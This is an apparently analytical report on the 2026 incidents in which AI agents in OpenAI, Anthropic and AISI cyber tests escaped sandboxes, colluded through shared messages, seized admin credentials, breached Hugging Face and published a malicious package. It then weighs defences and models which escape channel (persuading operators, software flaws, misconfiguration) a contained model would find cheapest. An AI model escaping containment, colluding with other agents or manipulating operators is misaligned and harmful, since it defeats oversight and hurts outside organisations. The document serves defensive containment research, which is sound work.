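Operators' mistakes and judgements contributed to all of the incidents, and no model had to influence the operators for this to happen. Some of the mistakes made the incidents possible. Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about the connection, and neither checked it thoroughly before the runs began. AISI staff had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI's shared login let agents leave messages for one another before they had exploited anything.

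Other mistakes gave the models a reason to look outside the test by leaving them no permitted way to finish. These included a practice target that shut down after 24 hours, a command for giving up that didn't work, and tasks without a solution. Anthropic tested this by replaying its research model's run with a legitimate way to abandon the task without penalty. The model took it every time, within four steps of discovering that its target was gone.

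OpenAI's decision on 27 June is the clearest case of staff seeing a warning and letting a run continue. Agents first broke into Hugging Face two weeks later, so there was time to prevent the attack, but stopping that one run would probably not have been enough. On 5 July, staff took the more drastic step of taking the whole server offline, and agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming. To prevent the attack, someone would have had to recognise that the agents were cooperating and would keep looking for a way out, and then keep the tests off until the agents could no longer reach the server.

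That was harder to see at the time. Scanning a network is normal in a hacking test, and each alert showed only part of the activity. The internal team that noticed the message board in May, the responders who saw it in June, and the leaders who approved the response in July do not seem to have had the same understanding of what was happening. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some of the early signs could have triggered an earlier response. It also calculates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

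AISI's staff faced an easier decision because data was leaving through an anonymity network and they quickly found a malicious proposal on a public website. Few people would let a test continue after that, so the comparison doesn't prove that AISI has better judgement. It does suggest that staff are more likely to stop a run when an alert shows harm to outsiders than when it shows odd behaviour inside the test network.

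Defences against manipulation would not have changed any of these decisions. A second approver might have questioned the advice on 27 June, but only if they knew something the first approver did not, such as what the other team had seen in May.

### Why these cases can't rank the escape channels

The agents in these cybersecurity tests were instructed to attack computers and had hours to try, so they would naturally look for technical routes. A model that answers employees' questions has other opportunities, and these incidents don't show which route it would choose. Some models have also tried to cross boundaries outside cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic built simulated tasks in software engineering and data work that a model couldn't complete without probing or breaking its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get past the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. An AI auditor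 had designed these situations to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates in normal work are probably lower.

Because the filters were missing, the cases are also limited evidence of how products behave. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure outside their task fell to less than 1% of its original level when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. This finding is less reassuring about containment during tests, since all three organisations ran these tests without such protections.

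The incident rates from these tests can't be fairly compared. Ten of AISI's 122 runs is about 8%, and six of the 141,006 that Anthropic first reviewed is about one in 23,500, but all of AISI's agents had internet access, while Anthropic's total includes every run in which access seemed possible. A fair comparison would require knowing how many of those runs actually had an open connection and an unreachable target, which nobody has published. OpenAI's 700 attackers are also not 700 separate cases, because they shared information and encouraged one another.

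Most of the facts come from the organisations that made the mistakes. Wijk and colleagues provide the main independent check, but OpenAI set the period they could investigate and could redact what they published. Their transcripts dated almost entirely from 7 July or later, and OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside their remit, so the account of the 27 June decision comes only from OpenAI. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the material. They did not catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

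Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents, with access to staff and a wide range of transcripts. The investigation will run for an initial eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report was much smaller. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the report itself, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. AISI also plans to have METR review its case.

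Outsiders can't easily tell how many incidents remain undisclosed. US congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container. In a follow-up letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the company had neither answered nor released the logs. A week later, Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January even though the company had just completed a large search for such cases.

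In an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR (2026) found no evidence that any agent had hacked a third party. But it has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That list covers much more than break-ins, and it can include only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed.

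## Studies of which defences reduce compromise

Employers have tested staff training in large randomised trials, but few other defences have such strong evidence. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review by Woods and Seymour, gathered 18 studies that linked security measures to real incidents, and none was a randomised trial. The table sorts defences by the strongest evidence for each.

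| Strongest evidence | Defences |
|---|---|
| Randomised trials | Staff training |
| Repeated test runs with and without the measure | Explicit limits in an AI agent's instructions |
| Comparisons of accounts with and without the measure | Multi-factor authentication |
| Before-and-after comparisons | Frequent practice with fake phishing emails |
| Insurers' claims data | Secure settings, fast patching, limited privileges, phishing-resistant login |
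| Single cases and expert advice | Help-desk call-backs, two-person approval, short-lived credentials, blocked outbound traffic, independent layers of isolation, checks that a closed path is closed |

Woods and Seymour found that reducing the attack surface, meaning the places where an intruder could try to get in, had the strongest link with fewer incidents, followed by fast patching. A low ranking doesn't mean that a defence works badly, because researchers can scan the internet for open ports and old software but can't see how a help desk checks its callers. The review warns against reading much into a lack of findings about measures that are hard to observe.

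### What insurers' claims can show

Insurers and brokers know what customers reported about their defences and which customers later suffered an attack. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* combines the two for the year from November 2020. For each defence, the broker's analysts divided the incident rate among organisations without it by the rate among those with it. A ratio of 2 means organisations without the defence had incidents twice as often.

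| Measure | Ratio | Organisations that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings | 5.58 | 96% |
| Control of administrator rights on employees' computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Target of patching high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Fake phishing emails at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| Target of patching critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |
| Multi-factor authentication for remote logins, administrators and sensitive data | 1.44 | Not given |

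The ratios are hard to interpret as the effect of each measure. Only 4% of organisations lacked the top measure, and a company that doesn't enforce its own settings probably neglects much else. Fast patching of critical flaws has a lower ratio than fast patching of less severe ones, although it should matter more. Organisations that required multi-factor authentication for administrators had incidents about 18% more often than those that didn't, perhaps because attractive targets are more likely to require it. Woods and Böhme show in *SoK* how simple correlations like these can mislead.

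An organisation's size can also obscure the effect of other factors. In one study that Woods and Seymour reviewed, the number of addresses and domains that web-hosting companies managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks. Adding dozens of security indicators explained another 3%.

### Logins that a fake website can't capture

Phishing-resistant login uses cryptographic keys that work only with the genuine website, as IBM's *What is phishing resistant MFA and how does it work?* explains. When an employee registers with a site, their phone, computer or physical security key creates a pair of keys for it. The device sends the site the public key and keeps the private key. At each login the site sends a random challenge, which the device signs with the private key. The browser gives the device the site's address, so a lookalike site can't obtain a signature that the real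 site would accept.

A six-digit code is not tied to a website in this way. It works for anyone who enters it on the real site before it expires, so a fake site can collect the code and pass it on to the real one.

Cloudflare (2022), an American internet-infrastructure company, described a phishing attack that tested this difference. Some employees fell for the messages, and Cloudflare found that three reached the page that asked for a code. They had no code to enter because the company's systems required a physical key. Around the same time, a very similar attack succeeded against Twilio, a communications company. This is one case, reported by a company that sells security products, and the two companies may have differed in other ways. The fake page also started to download remote-control software, which a login key can't stop.

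The best measurements of login defences cover older kinds of multi-factor authentication. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), Meyer, Burt and colleagues studied business accounts at Microsoft, their employer, between April and September 2022. They estimated that intruders got into 1.0071% of accounts without a second factor and 0.0079% of accounts with one, a reduction of 99.22%.

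Much of that reduction comes from how Meyer and colleagues scaled up a sample. Reviewers had confirmed 15,195 compromises among accounts without a second factor and 1,525 among accounts with one. Meyer and colleagues then estimated that the reviewers had found about 2.6% of the compromises in protected accounts but only about 0.2% in unprotected ones. If those shares had been equal, the reduction would be about 91%. In a more direct test of 7,861 accounts on which attackers had tried a leaked password, the second factor stopped 98.6% of the attacks. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66% of cases, and Microsoft's app failed in about 1%.

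Targeted attacks are harder to stop. In a 2019 Google study that Meyer and colleagues cite, extra login checks stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks but only 76% of targeted ones. The operators of a capable AI model would mostly have to worry about targeted attacks.

#### Why whole organisations benefit less

For organisations, the measured benefit is much smaller. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that organisations with phishing-resistant login were 9% less likely to suffer a breach than those with other kinds of multi-factor authentication. One likely reason is that an intruder needs only one account that the defence doesn't cover.

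Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts, and each faces the risk that Meyer and colleagues estimated. If every account has a second factor, the chance that an intruder gets into at least one is about 8%. If 50 accounts lack it, the chance rises to 44%. Change Healthcare had this problem. Woods told members of NAIC, the association of US insurance regulators, that the company had multi-factor authentication in some places but not on its remote-access system, according to the association's minutes (NAIC, 2024).

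Poor configuration can leave the same kind of gap. Risk & Insurance's *MFA Misconfiguration Is the Costliest Point of Failure in Manufacturing Cyber Claims* (2026) describes nearly five years of claims at the insurer Resilience. Misconfigured multi-factor authentication accounted for about 26% of manufacturers' losses, a lack of it for 8%, and software exploits for 13%. These are shares of the money lost, and the most expensive ransomware attack in the data, which succeeded because of a misconfiguration, could account for much of the 26%.

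Phishing-resistant login is spreading, but most employees don't use it yet. In FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026), 68% of organisations were deploying, piloting or rolling out passkeys, a common form of it. Okta's *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025* (2025) puts employees' use of phishing-resistant login at 14.0%, up from 8.6% a year earlier. Forrester's *Microsoft Makes Passkeys Default* (2026) reports that Microsoft planned to enable passkeys from September for users who relied on text or voice codes, and to retire those codes by February 2027. Attackers can still get in by deceiving people if a company keeps passwords as a fallback, or if its help desk will register a new device for a persuasive caller.

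### Help-desk checks and second approvals

In a call-back check, the help-desk agent ends the call, looks up the employee's number in the company's records and rings it. An impostor fails the check unless they control that number. Employees who have lost their phones can't answer, so the company needs another way to identify them, such as an in-person visit.

Only advice and individual cases support this check. Woods and Seymour report no results on call-backs or two-person approval. NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study* covers 10,402 claims, but it sorts them by causes such as ransomware and wire-transfer fraud, which don't show whether a call-back would have helped. The Clorox case suggests that having a rule isn't enough, since Clorox alleges that agents skipped a required identity check.

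A trial would be fairly cheap. Testers could pose as employees and call a help desk where half the agents, chosen at random, had to call the person back before resetting anything. If this rule cut the testers' success rate from 50% to 10%, about 20 calls to each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The trial would also show how often agents followed the rule.

Two-person approval is harder to test because companies approve dangerous exceptions less often than they reset passwords. The case for it rests on reasoning alone. Two-person approval depends on the second person checking independently and on approvers not habitually signing whatever a colleague has already signed.

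### Narrow and short-lived access

Least privilege means giving each account only the access its work requires. It can't prevent a deception, but it limits what the attacker gains. The best available evidence is the ratio of 2.92 for controlling administrator rights, though well-run companies may both control these rights and be safer for other reasons. CISA's exercises show how limiting access helps, because its testers repeatedly used accounts with excessive rights to turn an ordinary foothold into control of a network.

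No comparable figure exists for short-lived credentials. They should limit the damage from theft, because a stolen login that expires in an hour can't be used next week. But they fail if the intruder controls the system that issues them. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents found key material that earlier agents had left in the package server's storage and used it to issue themselves new administrator credentials. A shorter expiry time would not have stopped them, because they could have issued another credential whenever one expired.

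### Patching

The evidence for patching is among the most consistent, although it is also correlational. Woods and Seymour cite the insurer Coalition, which found that customers with one unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to make a claim, and that customers using software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely.

Organisations are nevertheless falling behind on patching. Verizon found that in 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of those known to be under attack, down from 38% the year before. The median repair time rose from 32 days to 43. These figures don't measure how much patching protects organisations.

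Returning to 32 days would still leave a company exposed to the first attacks. Team Cymru's *Coalition's Daniel Woods on What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Security Controls* reports that intruders exploit new flaws within 24 to 48 hours of disclosure. Automation may help more than a better ranking of flaws. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) describes claims data in which automated patching was more strongly linked to fewer breaches than relying on severity scores alone.

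Removing an exposed system avoids the race to patch it. Half of Coalition's ransomware cases began at a firewall or a virtual private network (VPN), a common way for staff to connect from outside. In 40% to 60% of those cases, the intruder used stolen credentials, so a patch would not have helped. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks* reports that another insurer, At-Bay, traced 73% of its 2025 ransomware cases with a known entry point to VPNs. At-Bay advises customers to retire vulnerable VPNs.

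The 2026 incidents show that patching can close some of an AI's escape routes but not others. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents got out of a container by using a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel, for which an exploit was already public. Prompt patching would have closed that route. But no patch existed for the flaws they had found in the package server, and the emergency repairs to that server in early July held for only about a day of testing.

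### Closing the exits and checking them

Blocking outbound traffic by default limits a machine to approved destinations. No study has measured how much this reduces breaches, but the OpenAI case shows how an agent can get around it. On 9 July an agent took full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, but the agent then got out through the package server, which it was allowed to use. A developer who blocks traffic by default therefore has to defend each permitted service as carefully as the boundary.

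Layers of isolation, like two approvers, help most when they don't share a weakness. Suppose each of two layers fails against one attack in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail against one attack in 10,000. If a tenth of each layer's failures come from a shared service that defeats both, both fail against about one attack in 1,000. OpenAI's sandbox and its network controls were separate, but both had to allow traffic to the same server.

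Checking that a path is closed is simpler than either measure. Someone tries to connect from inside the sandbox and confirms that the attempt fails. This check would have revealed the open connection behind Anthropic's four incidents. Anthropic reported that later checks on its own sandboxes found various misconfigurations that models had used, but that none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

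Mistakes can last a long time if nobody looks for them. The suppliers in Verizon's data took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and faulty permissions on cloud accounts. One check is not enough, because a later change to another system can reopen a path for attackers.

### What the three organisations changed

The table sorts the main changes by what they protect against. Anthropic has also asked partners that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to adopt its sandbox checks.

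| Organisation | Protecting people's decisions | Catching mistakes | Hardening software |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rule that staff pause a run when in doubt, and clearer authority to stop one | Regular tests of its controls by its own models | Virtual-machine sandboxes, two separate layers of network limits, fewer permitted destinations |
| Anthropic | Stricter criteria for dismissing warnings about faulty training tasks | Checks that each sandbox is sealed and each task solvable, and explicit limits in prompts | Stronger isolation, and a monitor that blocks escape attempts |
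| AISI | A requirement to justify internet access | Extra checks that tasks are solvable | Finer network controls, and monitoring that can block actions during a run |

Monitoring during a run fits more than one column, because it can catch a model using either a faulty setting or a software flaw. Some of the changes began months before the incidents. Anthropic had already started blocking outbound traffic by default on its computing clusters and reducing the number of accounts with permanent access, but it says this work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by partners.

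Announcing a change doesn't show that it works, and some of these changes were still being developed when the organisations announced them. The best evidence is for explicit limits in prompts, which stopped Opus 4.7 from acting against the real company in Anthropic's replays. The replays tested what the model was inclined to do, so they give no assurance against a model that ignores its instructions.

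The evidence for monitoring is mixed. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have caught the Hugging Face attack in time, but the staff who made the estimate had already studied that attack. Anthropic advised partners in August to monitor a model's reasoning as well as its actions, but in its later experiment with Mythos 5, the monitor did much better without the reasoning.

OpenAI's new rule for staff addresses the decision on 27 June to let a run continue after responders saw a warning. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the run. A one-hour response would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where agents took almost 13 hours to get from their first commands to administrator-level access. It would have been too slow for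 the malicious package that Mythos 5 published, which 15 systems installed in about an hour.

None of the three organisations announced two-person approval for exceptions or a defence against a model that manipulates its operators. This is understandable, since no operator had let a model out at the model's request, but both defences remain untested.

### Whether people are the weakest link

The training trials found that training barely reduces clicks on phishing links, and somebody in a large company will nearly always click. This gives some support to security professionals who call people the weakest link. But the fault lies with any procedure that gives an intruder access as soon as one person is deceived, because if the employee who clicked were replaced, someone else would click. Cloudflare's employees were as easy to deceive as those at other companies, but the attackers still couldn't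 log in.

Security still depends on people even with better procedures. A bribed employee can use a security key as easily as an honest one, and someone must have the authority to replace lost keys or open a network route. Companies also have to notice when staff work around a rule because it slows them down.

People sometimes stop attacks that technical controls let through, as the open-source maintainer did by refusing the malicious code from AISI's agent. AISI acknowledges that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. An agent that can approach many maintainers will probably find one who is tired or busy, so one maintainer's refusal is a poor reason to rely on a single person's approval.

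## Weighing the channels in five containment designs

To decide which defence to add next, a developer needs to know which escape channel is currently easiest for the model, as well as which defences work. Each repair can change which channel is easiest.

### What a successful escape costs

Suppose an attacker spends resources worth *c* on each attempt through a channel, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. Somebody notices an attempt with probability *d*, and the attacker then loses a further *L*. An attacker who keeps trying needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so the expected total loss per success is (*c* + *dL*)/*p*. An attacker who plans ahead uses the channel where this figure is lowest.

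The table uses invented numbers to show how the formula behaves. Getting noticed costs the attacker $10,000 in every row.

| Channel | Cost of an attempt | Chance of success | Chance that somebody notices | Cost per success if nobody is watching | Cost per success with detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading a person | $5 | 1% | 20% | $500 | $200,500 |
| Exploiting a software flaw | $1,500 | 5% | 10% | $30,000 | $50,000 |
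| Finding a misconfiguration | $50 | 10% | 2% | $500 | $2,500 |

Without detection, persuasion costs as little as finding a misconfiguration. Detection makes persuasion 80 times as expensive, because an operator who refuses a strange request can report it, while a blocked connection may leave only a line in a log. If operators reported 2% of attempts instead of 20%, persuasion would cost $20,500 per success, making it cheaper than exploiting software. In this example, doubling how often operators report attempts protects a sandbox about as well as halving how often they give in.

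The developer pays for a contained model's computing power, so *c* is close to zero for the model, and *L* is whatever the model stands to lose if the developer shuts it down or retrains it. The comparison between channels then depends mainly on *d*/*p*, and detection is almost the only deterrent a defender controls. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with models' capabilities. Anthropic's late discovery of its fourth incident supports this, since the AI agents that first searched its transcripts missed the set containing that incident.

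The cost of an attempt can also fall after the first success. In a report on protecting AI models from theft, the research organisation RAND (2024) warns against judging a system's security by what an exploit costs to develop, because a state that already has one can reuse it for much less. Agents that share the exploits they find can likewise reuse them without having to develop them again.

The agents in the 2026 incidents were trying to finish tasks, and there is little sign that they compared channels in this way. A defender can still sensibly assume a careful planner, since a model that searches haphazardly may find the easiest route by chance.

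### How attackers respond to a repair

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Varian describes three ways a city's defence can depend on several people's work. In the first, the strength of the wall depends on everybody's combined effort. In the second, the weakest-link case, the wall is only as good as its lowest point. In the third, the city has several walls, and only the highest matters.

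In the weakest-link case, security depends on the party with the least to gain from the work relative to the effort it takes. Adding more parties makes the system less reliable, because one of them is more likely to find the work unusually burdensome. A sandbox maintained by several teams and an outside company has this problem. Varian also finds that making each party pay for the damage it causes is generally not enough in this case, and that a required standard of care works better. The practices Anthropic asks its outside evaluators to follow resemble such a standard, though they are commitments to a customer rather than law.

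Varian then adds an attacker whose effort cancels out some of the defender's. If effort is less of a burden for the defender, relative to what each side has at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it away. If effort is less of a burden for the attacker, the defender has to do everything possible and the attacker keeps attacking. A model running on the developer's computers is like this second attacker unless detection gives it something to lose by trying.

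*The Weakest Link Fallacy* objects to the whole comparison, pointing out that engineers build good security systems with spare capacity rather than as chains, just as an aeroplane can fly after losing an engine. This is right about layers along a single route, where one can hold after another fails, but it is less reassuring about separate routes. RAND describes different kinds of attack as independent paths to the same target, so money spent on one does not make up for a gap in another. A sandbox can have excellent layers against software exploits and still have an operator who can switch them all off.

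A developer also rarely knows which link is weakest. Böhme and Moore (2010) modeled this uncertainty. The defender ranks the possible attacks by how much they probably cost the attacker, but the ranking may be wrong. The attacker knows the true costs and uses the cheapest attack that makes a profit. In the next round the defender can protect against that attack, and the attacker moves to the next cheapest. British payment cards followed this pattern. When banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases made without the physical card rose sharply.

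Böhme and Moore found that it can be rational to wait to buy some defences until an attack shows which are needed. In an example with 25 possible attacks and moderate uncertainty, a defender who had to buy everything in advance chose 12 defences, suffered attacks in 2.4% of rounds, and earned a 31% return on the money spent. A defender who could add more later started with nine, suffered attacks in 6.1% of rounds, and earned a 53% return. When uncertainty was much greater, the defender who had to buy in advance bought nothing.

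That advice makes sense only if the defender can tolerate the losses from an attack. In Böhme and Moore's example, each attack costs $25,000 and the asset is worth $1 million, and they leave out harm to the public. An escaped model could harm people who never agreed to the risk, so waiting for a real escape would be a bad way to find the weakest link.

A developer can get much of the same information from tests. Anthropic now advises evaluators to have the model examine the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape under close human supervision, with no internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The evaluators tell the model to stop and report if it succeeds. Such a test can reveal the easiest technical route out before anyone outside gets hurt, but it gives no information about the operators.

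*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) extends Gordon and Loeb's standard model of how much an organisation should invest in protecting information. When the attacker can adapt to the defences, the best investment is generally much higher. It can also jump suddenly as the system's initial vulnerability changes, so a small error in a developer's estimate of that vulnerability may lead them to spend a very different amount.

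### A worked allocation

If a sandbox has three independent escape channels, and channel *i* is breached with probability *p*ᵢ over some period, the chance that at least one is breached is 1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ). This is one minus the product of the chances that each channel holds. The percentages below are illustrative, not estimates of any real system.

| Situation | Person | Software | Misconfiguration | Total escape risk |
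|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15.4% |
| Halve misconfiguration | 1% | 5% | 5% | 10.7% |
| Halve software | 1% | 2.5% | 10% | 13.1% |
| Halve the person channel | 0.5% | 5% | 10% | 14.9% |
| After hardening software and settings | 1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Then halve misconfiguration | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| Then halve the person channel | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

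Before the hardening, halving misconfiguration removes 11 times as much risk as halving the person channel, but afterwards halving the person channel removes five times as much as halving misconfiguration. This is the main argument for fixing settings and software first, then turning to defences that protect operators' decisions and credentials.

But the value of protecting operators hardly changes. Halving the person channel removes 0.43 percentage points of risk at the start and 0.50 points after the hardening. Protecting them looks more important later because less remains to fix elsewhere. A cheap defence for operators, such as a rule that nobody may open a network route alone, can therefore be worth adopting on the first day, but an expensive one that takes money from checking the settings should wait.

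This conclusion depends on the table's total risk, which assumes that the model tries every channel. If the model can try only one and knows which is best, the initial risk is 10%, and protecting the operators does not reduce it until the other two channels are harder to get through than the operators. After the hardening, such a model would target the operators, and halving their chance of giving in would halve the total risk.

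Most developers are probably closer to the first row than to the hardened one. In *Out of Bounds*, a commentary for the think tank CSIS, Mehta (2026) argues that the attack on Hugging Face exposed deep flaws in the leading AI developers' security practices. The 2026 incidents also began with technical openings and internet access that no model had persuaded anyone to grant.

The 1% estimate for the person channel is the least certain of the three numbers. If the true figure could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the total risk ranges from 14.6% to 23% before the hardening and from 0.5% to 10.4% after it. The developer of the hardened sandbox therefore can't tell whether it is very good or rather poor. Testing whether trained operators can be persuaded would therefore be most useful to developers who have already done the technical work.

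### Repeated attempts, shared failures and detection

Repeated attempts help a model more with persuasion than with finding a misconfiguration. If all the settings are right and nobody changes them, the hundredth search for a mistake fails just like the first. Each attempt at persuasion has a partly new chance of working, since the operator may be more tired or the argument better. In the hardened sandbox, 100 independent conversations would raise the risk through the person channel from 1% to 63%, while the risk from misconfiguration would stay at 0.2%. The 63% figure is too high, because people who refuse once tend to refuse again, but the risk from persuasion would still rise with more attempts.

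But settings don't stay fixed for long. OpenAI warns that gaps often appear through several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. Even if repeated attempts against the same settings don't give the model new chances, each new environment or update is another chance for someone to make a mistake.

Reporting failed attempts limits what a model can gain by repeatedly trying to persuade operators. If the developer shuts the model down after the first report, the chance that it ever succeeds is *p*/(*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)), where *d* is now the chance that an operator reports a failed attempt. If *p* is 1% and operators report one failed attempt in five, the model has about a 5% chance of success, however long it keeps trying. If they report only one in 50, the chance is 34%. This protection depends on the developer making reporting easy and acting on the first report, even when the request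 looks harmless.

Channels can also fail together, as when a rushed launch leaves both a wrong setting and overworked reviewers. For a single sandbox, this overlap makes little difference to the total risk. With the starting numbers above, the risk is 10% if the failures overlap as much as possible and 16% if they never overlap.

Shared weaknesses matter more when a developer runs many copies of a sandbox. Suppose there are 100 identical sandboxes, each with a 15.4% risk of failure. If the failures are independent, about 15 sandboxes will probably fail. If the sandboxes all share the same weaknesses, there is a 15.4% chance that all of them fail and an 84.6% chance that none do. Agents that exchange messages, as OpenAI's did, can make otherwise independent failures more likely to happen together.

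Even the rate of past incidents is hard to use for this reason. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs. If every run carried that risk independently, another 10,000 runs would have about a 35% chance of at least one break-in. But four of the six runs involved the same scenario and the same victim. Counting those four as one incident lowers the figure to 19%, and neither figure would apply to a developer with different tests.

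### What RAND's security levels cover

RAND's report is the most detailed public guide to how much security an AI developer needs against a given attacker. It covers the theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. RAND drew on interviews with about 30 experts, listed 38 kinds of attack, and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

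| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent security layers required |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate attempts | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Two |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Four |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Eight |

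RAND's definition first includes insiders at SL3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. SL3 requires several people to authorise sensitive access and reduces the number of people who have it. Some experts thought weights could not be secure unless at most a few dozen people had access, while others considered such a limit unnecessary or impractical. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5.

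Some developers may have had trouble meeting much lower security levels. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that model weights are sometimes still on researchers' own laptops, although SL2 already requires developers to keep them only on servers.

The experts mostly agreed about ordinary digital attacks, such as exploiting software or stealing credentials. Their estimates varied widely for physical attacks, supply-chain attacks, and attacks through people, such as bribery and extortion. Attacks through people are therefore among the hardest to quantify, even when the attackers are human spies.

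#### Why theft by people differs from escape by a model

RAND estimates that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so a thief would have to move a lot of data. SL4 uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. At one megabit per second, copying two terabytes would take about six months, while sending a hundred kilobytes of commands would take less than a second. The limit would therefore be a strong defence against theft. It would also help against a model that tried to copy itself elsewhere, but it would do almost nothing to stop a model that stays on the developer's computers and sends instructions to other systems, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

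Thieves and models also need help from different people. A thief looks for an employee with access to the weights, and the thief can offer money, make threats or get an accomplice hired. Of RAND's 38 kinds of attack, 12 use human intelligence or physical access, including armed break-ins. A model could not carry out most of those without human help. It needs somebody who can change its access or will carry out a risky action for it, and that person may have no access to the weights. A developer that protects only the employees who can copy weights may fail to protect an engineer who can open a network route.

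People matter even more when the secret is small. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts RAND's framework to the techniques that make models better. An employee can give away some of these techniques in a short conversation, so technical controls are not enough, and the main defence is to limit how much any one person knows. A model's escape lies somewhere between the two kinds of theft. The model has to find a technical opening or persuade someone, but persuading one person with the right authority can be enough.

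RAND's levels are a good guide to protecting a developer from outsiders and disloyal staff. Many of the measures, such as narrow access and independent layers, also help contain a model, but reaching SL3 would not show that a developer's sandboxes can hold one.

### The five designs

The table applies the cost model to five common designs. The rankings are judgements, because nobody has measured *p* and *d* for all three channels in any of these designs.

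| Design | Channel likely to be cheapest | Confidence | First defence to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed system with few readers | Persuading a reader | Low to moderate | Separate reading from the power to change access |
| Sandbox with a package server | A software flaw in the server | Fairly high | Remove the server's own route to the internet |
| Sandbox with internet access | Misconfiguration, first in the sandbox and then at other organisations | High | Test the connection before every run, and block out-of-scope actions if access is deliberate |
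| Internal coding agent with credentials | Misconfiguration, in the form of excess permissions | Moderate | Cut permissions to what each task needs |
| Public agent with tools | Users who approve too much | Low | Automatic review that can block risky actions |

#### A sealed system with few readers

This model has no network connection, and a handful of people read what it writes. If the isolation is sound, those readers are probably its easiest way out. Babcock and colleagues explain that a model attacking the software has to get through each layer in turn, but its output can lead to control further out without defeating the layers in between. Suppose four independent layers each fail against one attack in ten. The software route then works one time in 10,000, so a reader who gives in one time in 100 is 100 times as likely to let the model out.

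This ranking rests mostly on that argument. The persuasion trials show that models can influence volunteers, but trained readers may be much more resistant. The seal may also be weaker than it looks. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues reported that every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they examined had had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years. Disconnecting the network would not stop a model from using such a flaw to tamper with its test results or the monitoring.

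The first safeguard to add should be a division of roles, so that the people who talk to the model can't change its access. Anyone the model persuaded would then have to convince a colleague who wasn't in the conversation. That colleague should see the request and the technical facts, but not the model's argument for the request. Dividing roles would limit the model's usefulness far less than restricting it to multiple-choice answers.

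A model could also influence the people who read its logs. Babcock and colleagues suggest that an alarm might even need to hide some details of what triggered it, in case a very capable model used the alarm to influence whoever investigated.

#### A sandbox with a package server

OpenAI gave its sandboxes a package server partly for security, so that they didn't have to contact public sites directly, but the server became the way out of the sandboxes.

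Software is likely to be the easiest channel here because the server is a complicated program that every agent is allowed to use. All the evidence that agents will exploit it comes from OpenAI, but agents there kept finding new flaws after repairs. Operators are a less attractive target while this route exists. No human has to approve an ordinary package request, so an agent can keep trying without talking to anyone.

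Because patching can't close unknown flaws, the developer should also limit what an agent could gain by taking over the server. Staff could load approved packages from a separate machine and give the server no internet connection. An agent that took over the server would then need to defeat another barrier.

OpenAI went further and removed the package server from its research sandboxes. High-risk work may now use only a service that supplies stored copies of internet content, and only when a task needs it. This is safer if the service is simpler than the package server was.

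#### A sandbox with internet access

A model with an open connection can affect outsiders without escaping. If the access is a mistake, the misconfiguration has already happened. Anthropic's incidents show that getting into other organisations can then take little effort too. The evidence is stronger for this design than for the other four, because it comes from two testing organisations and several models.

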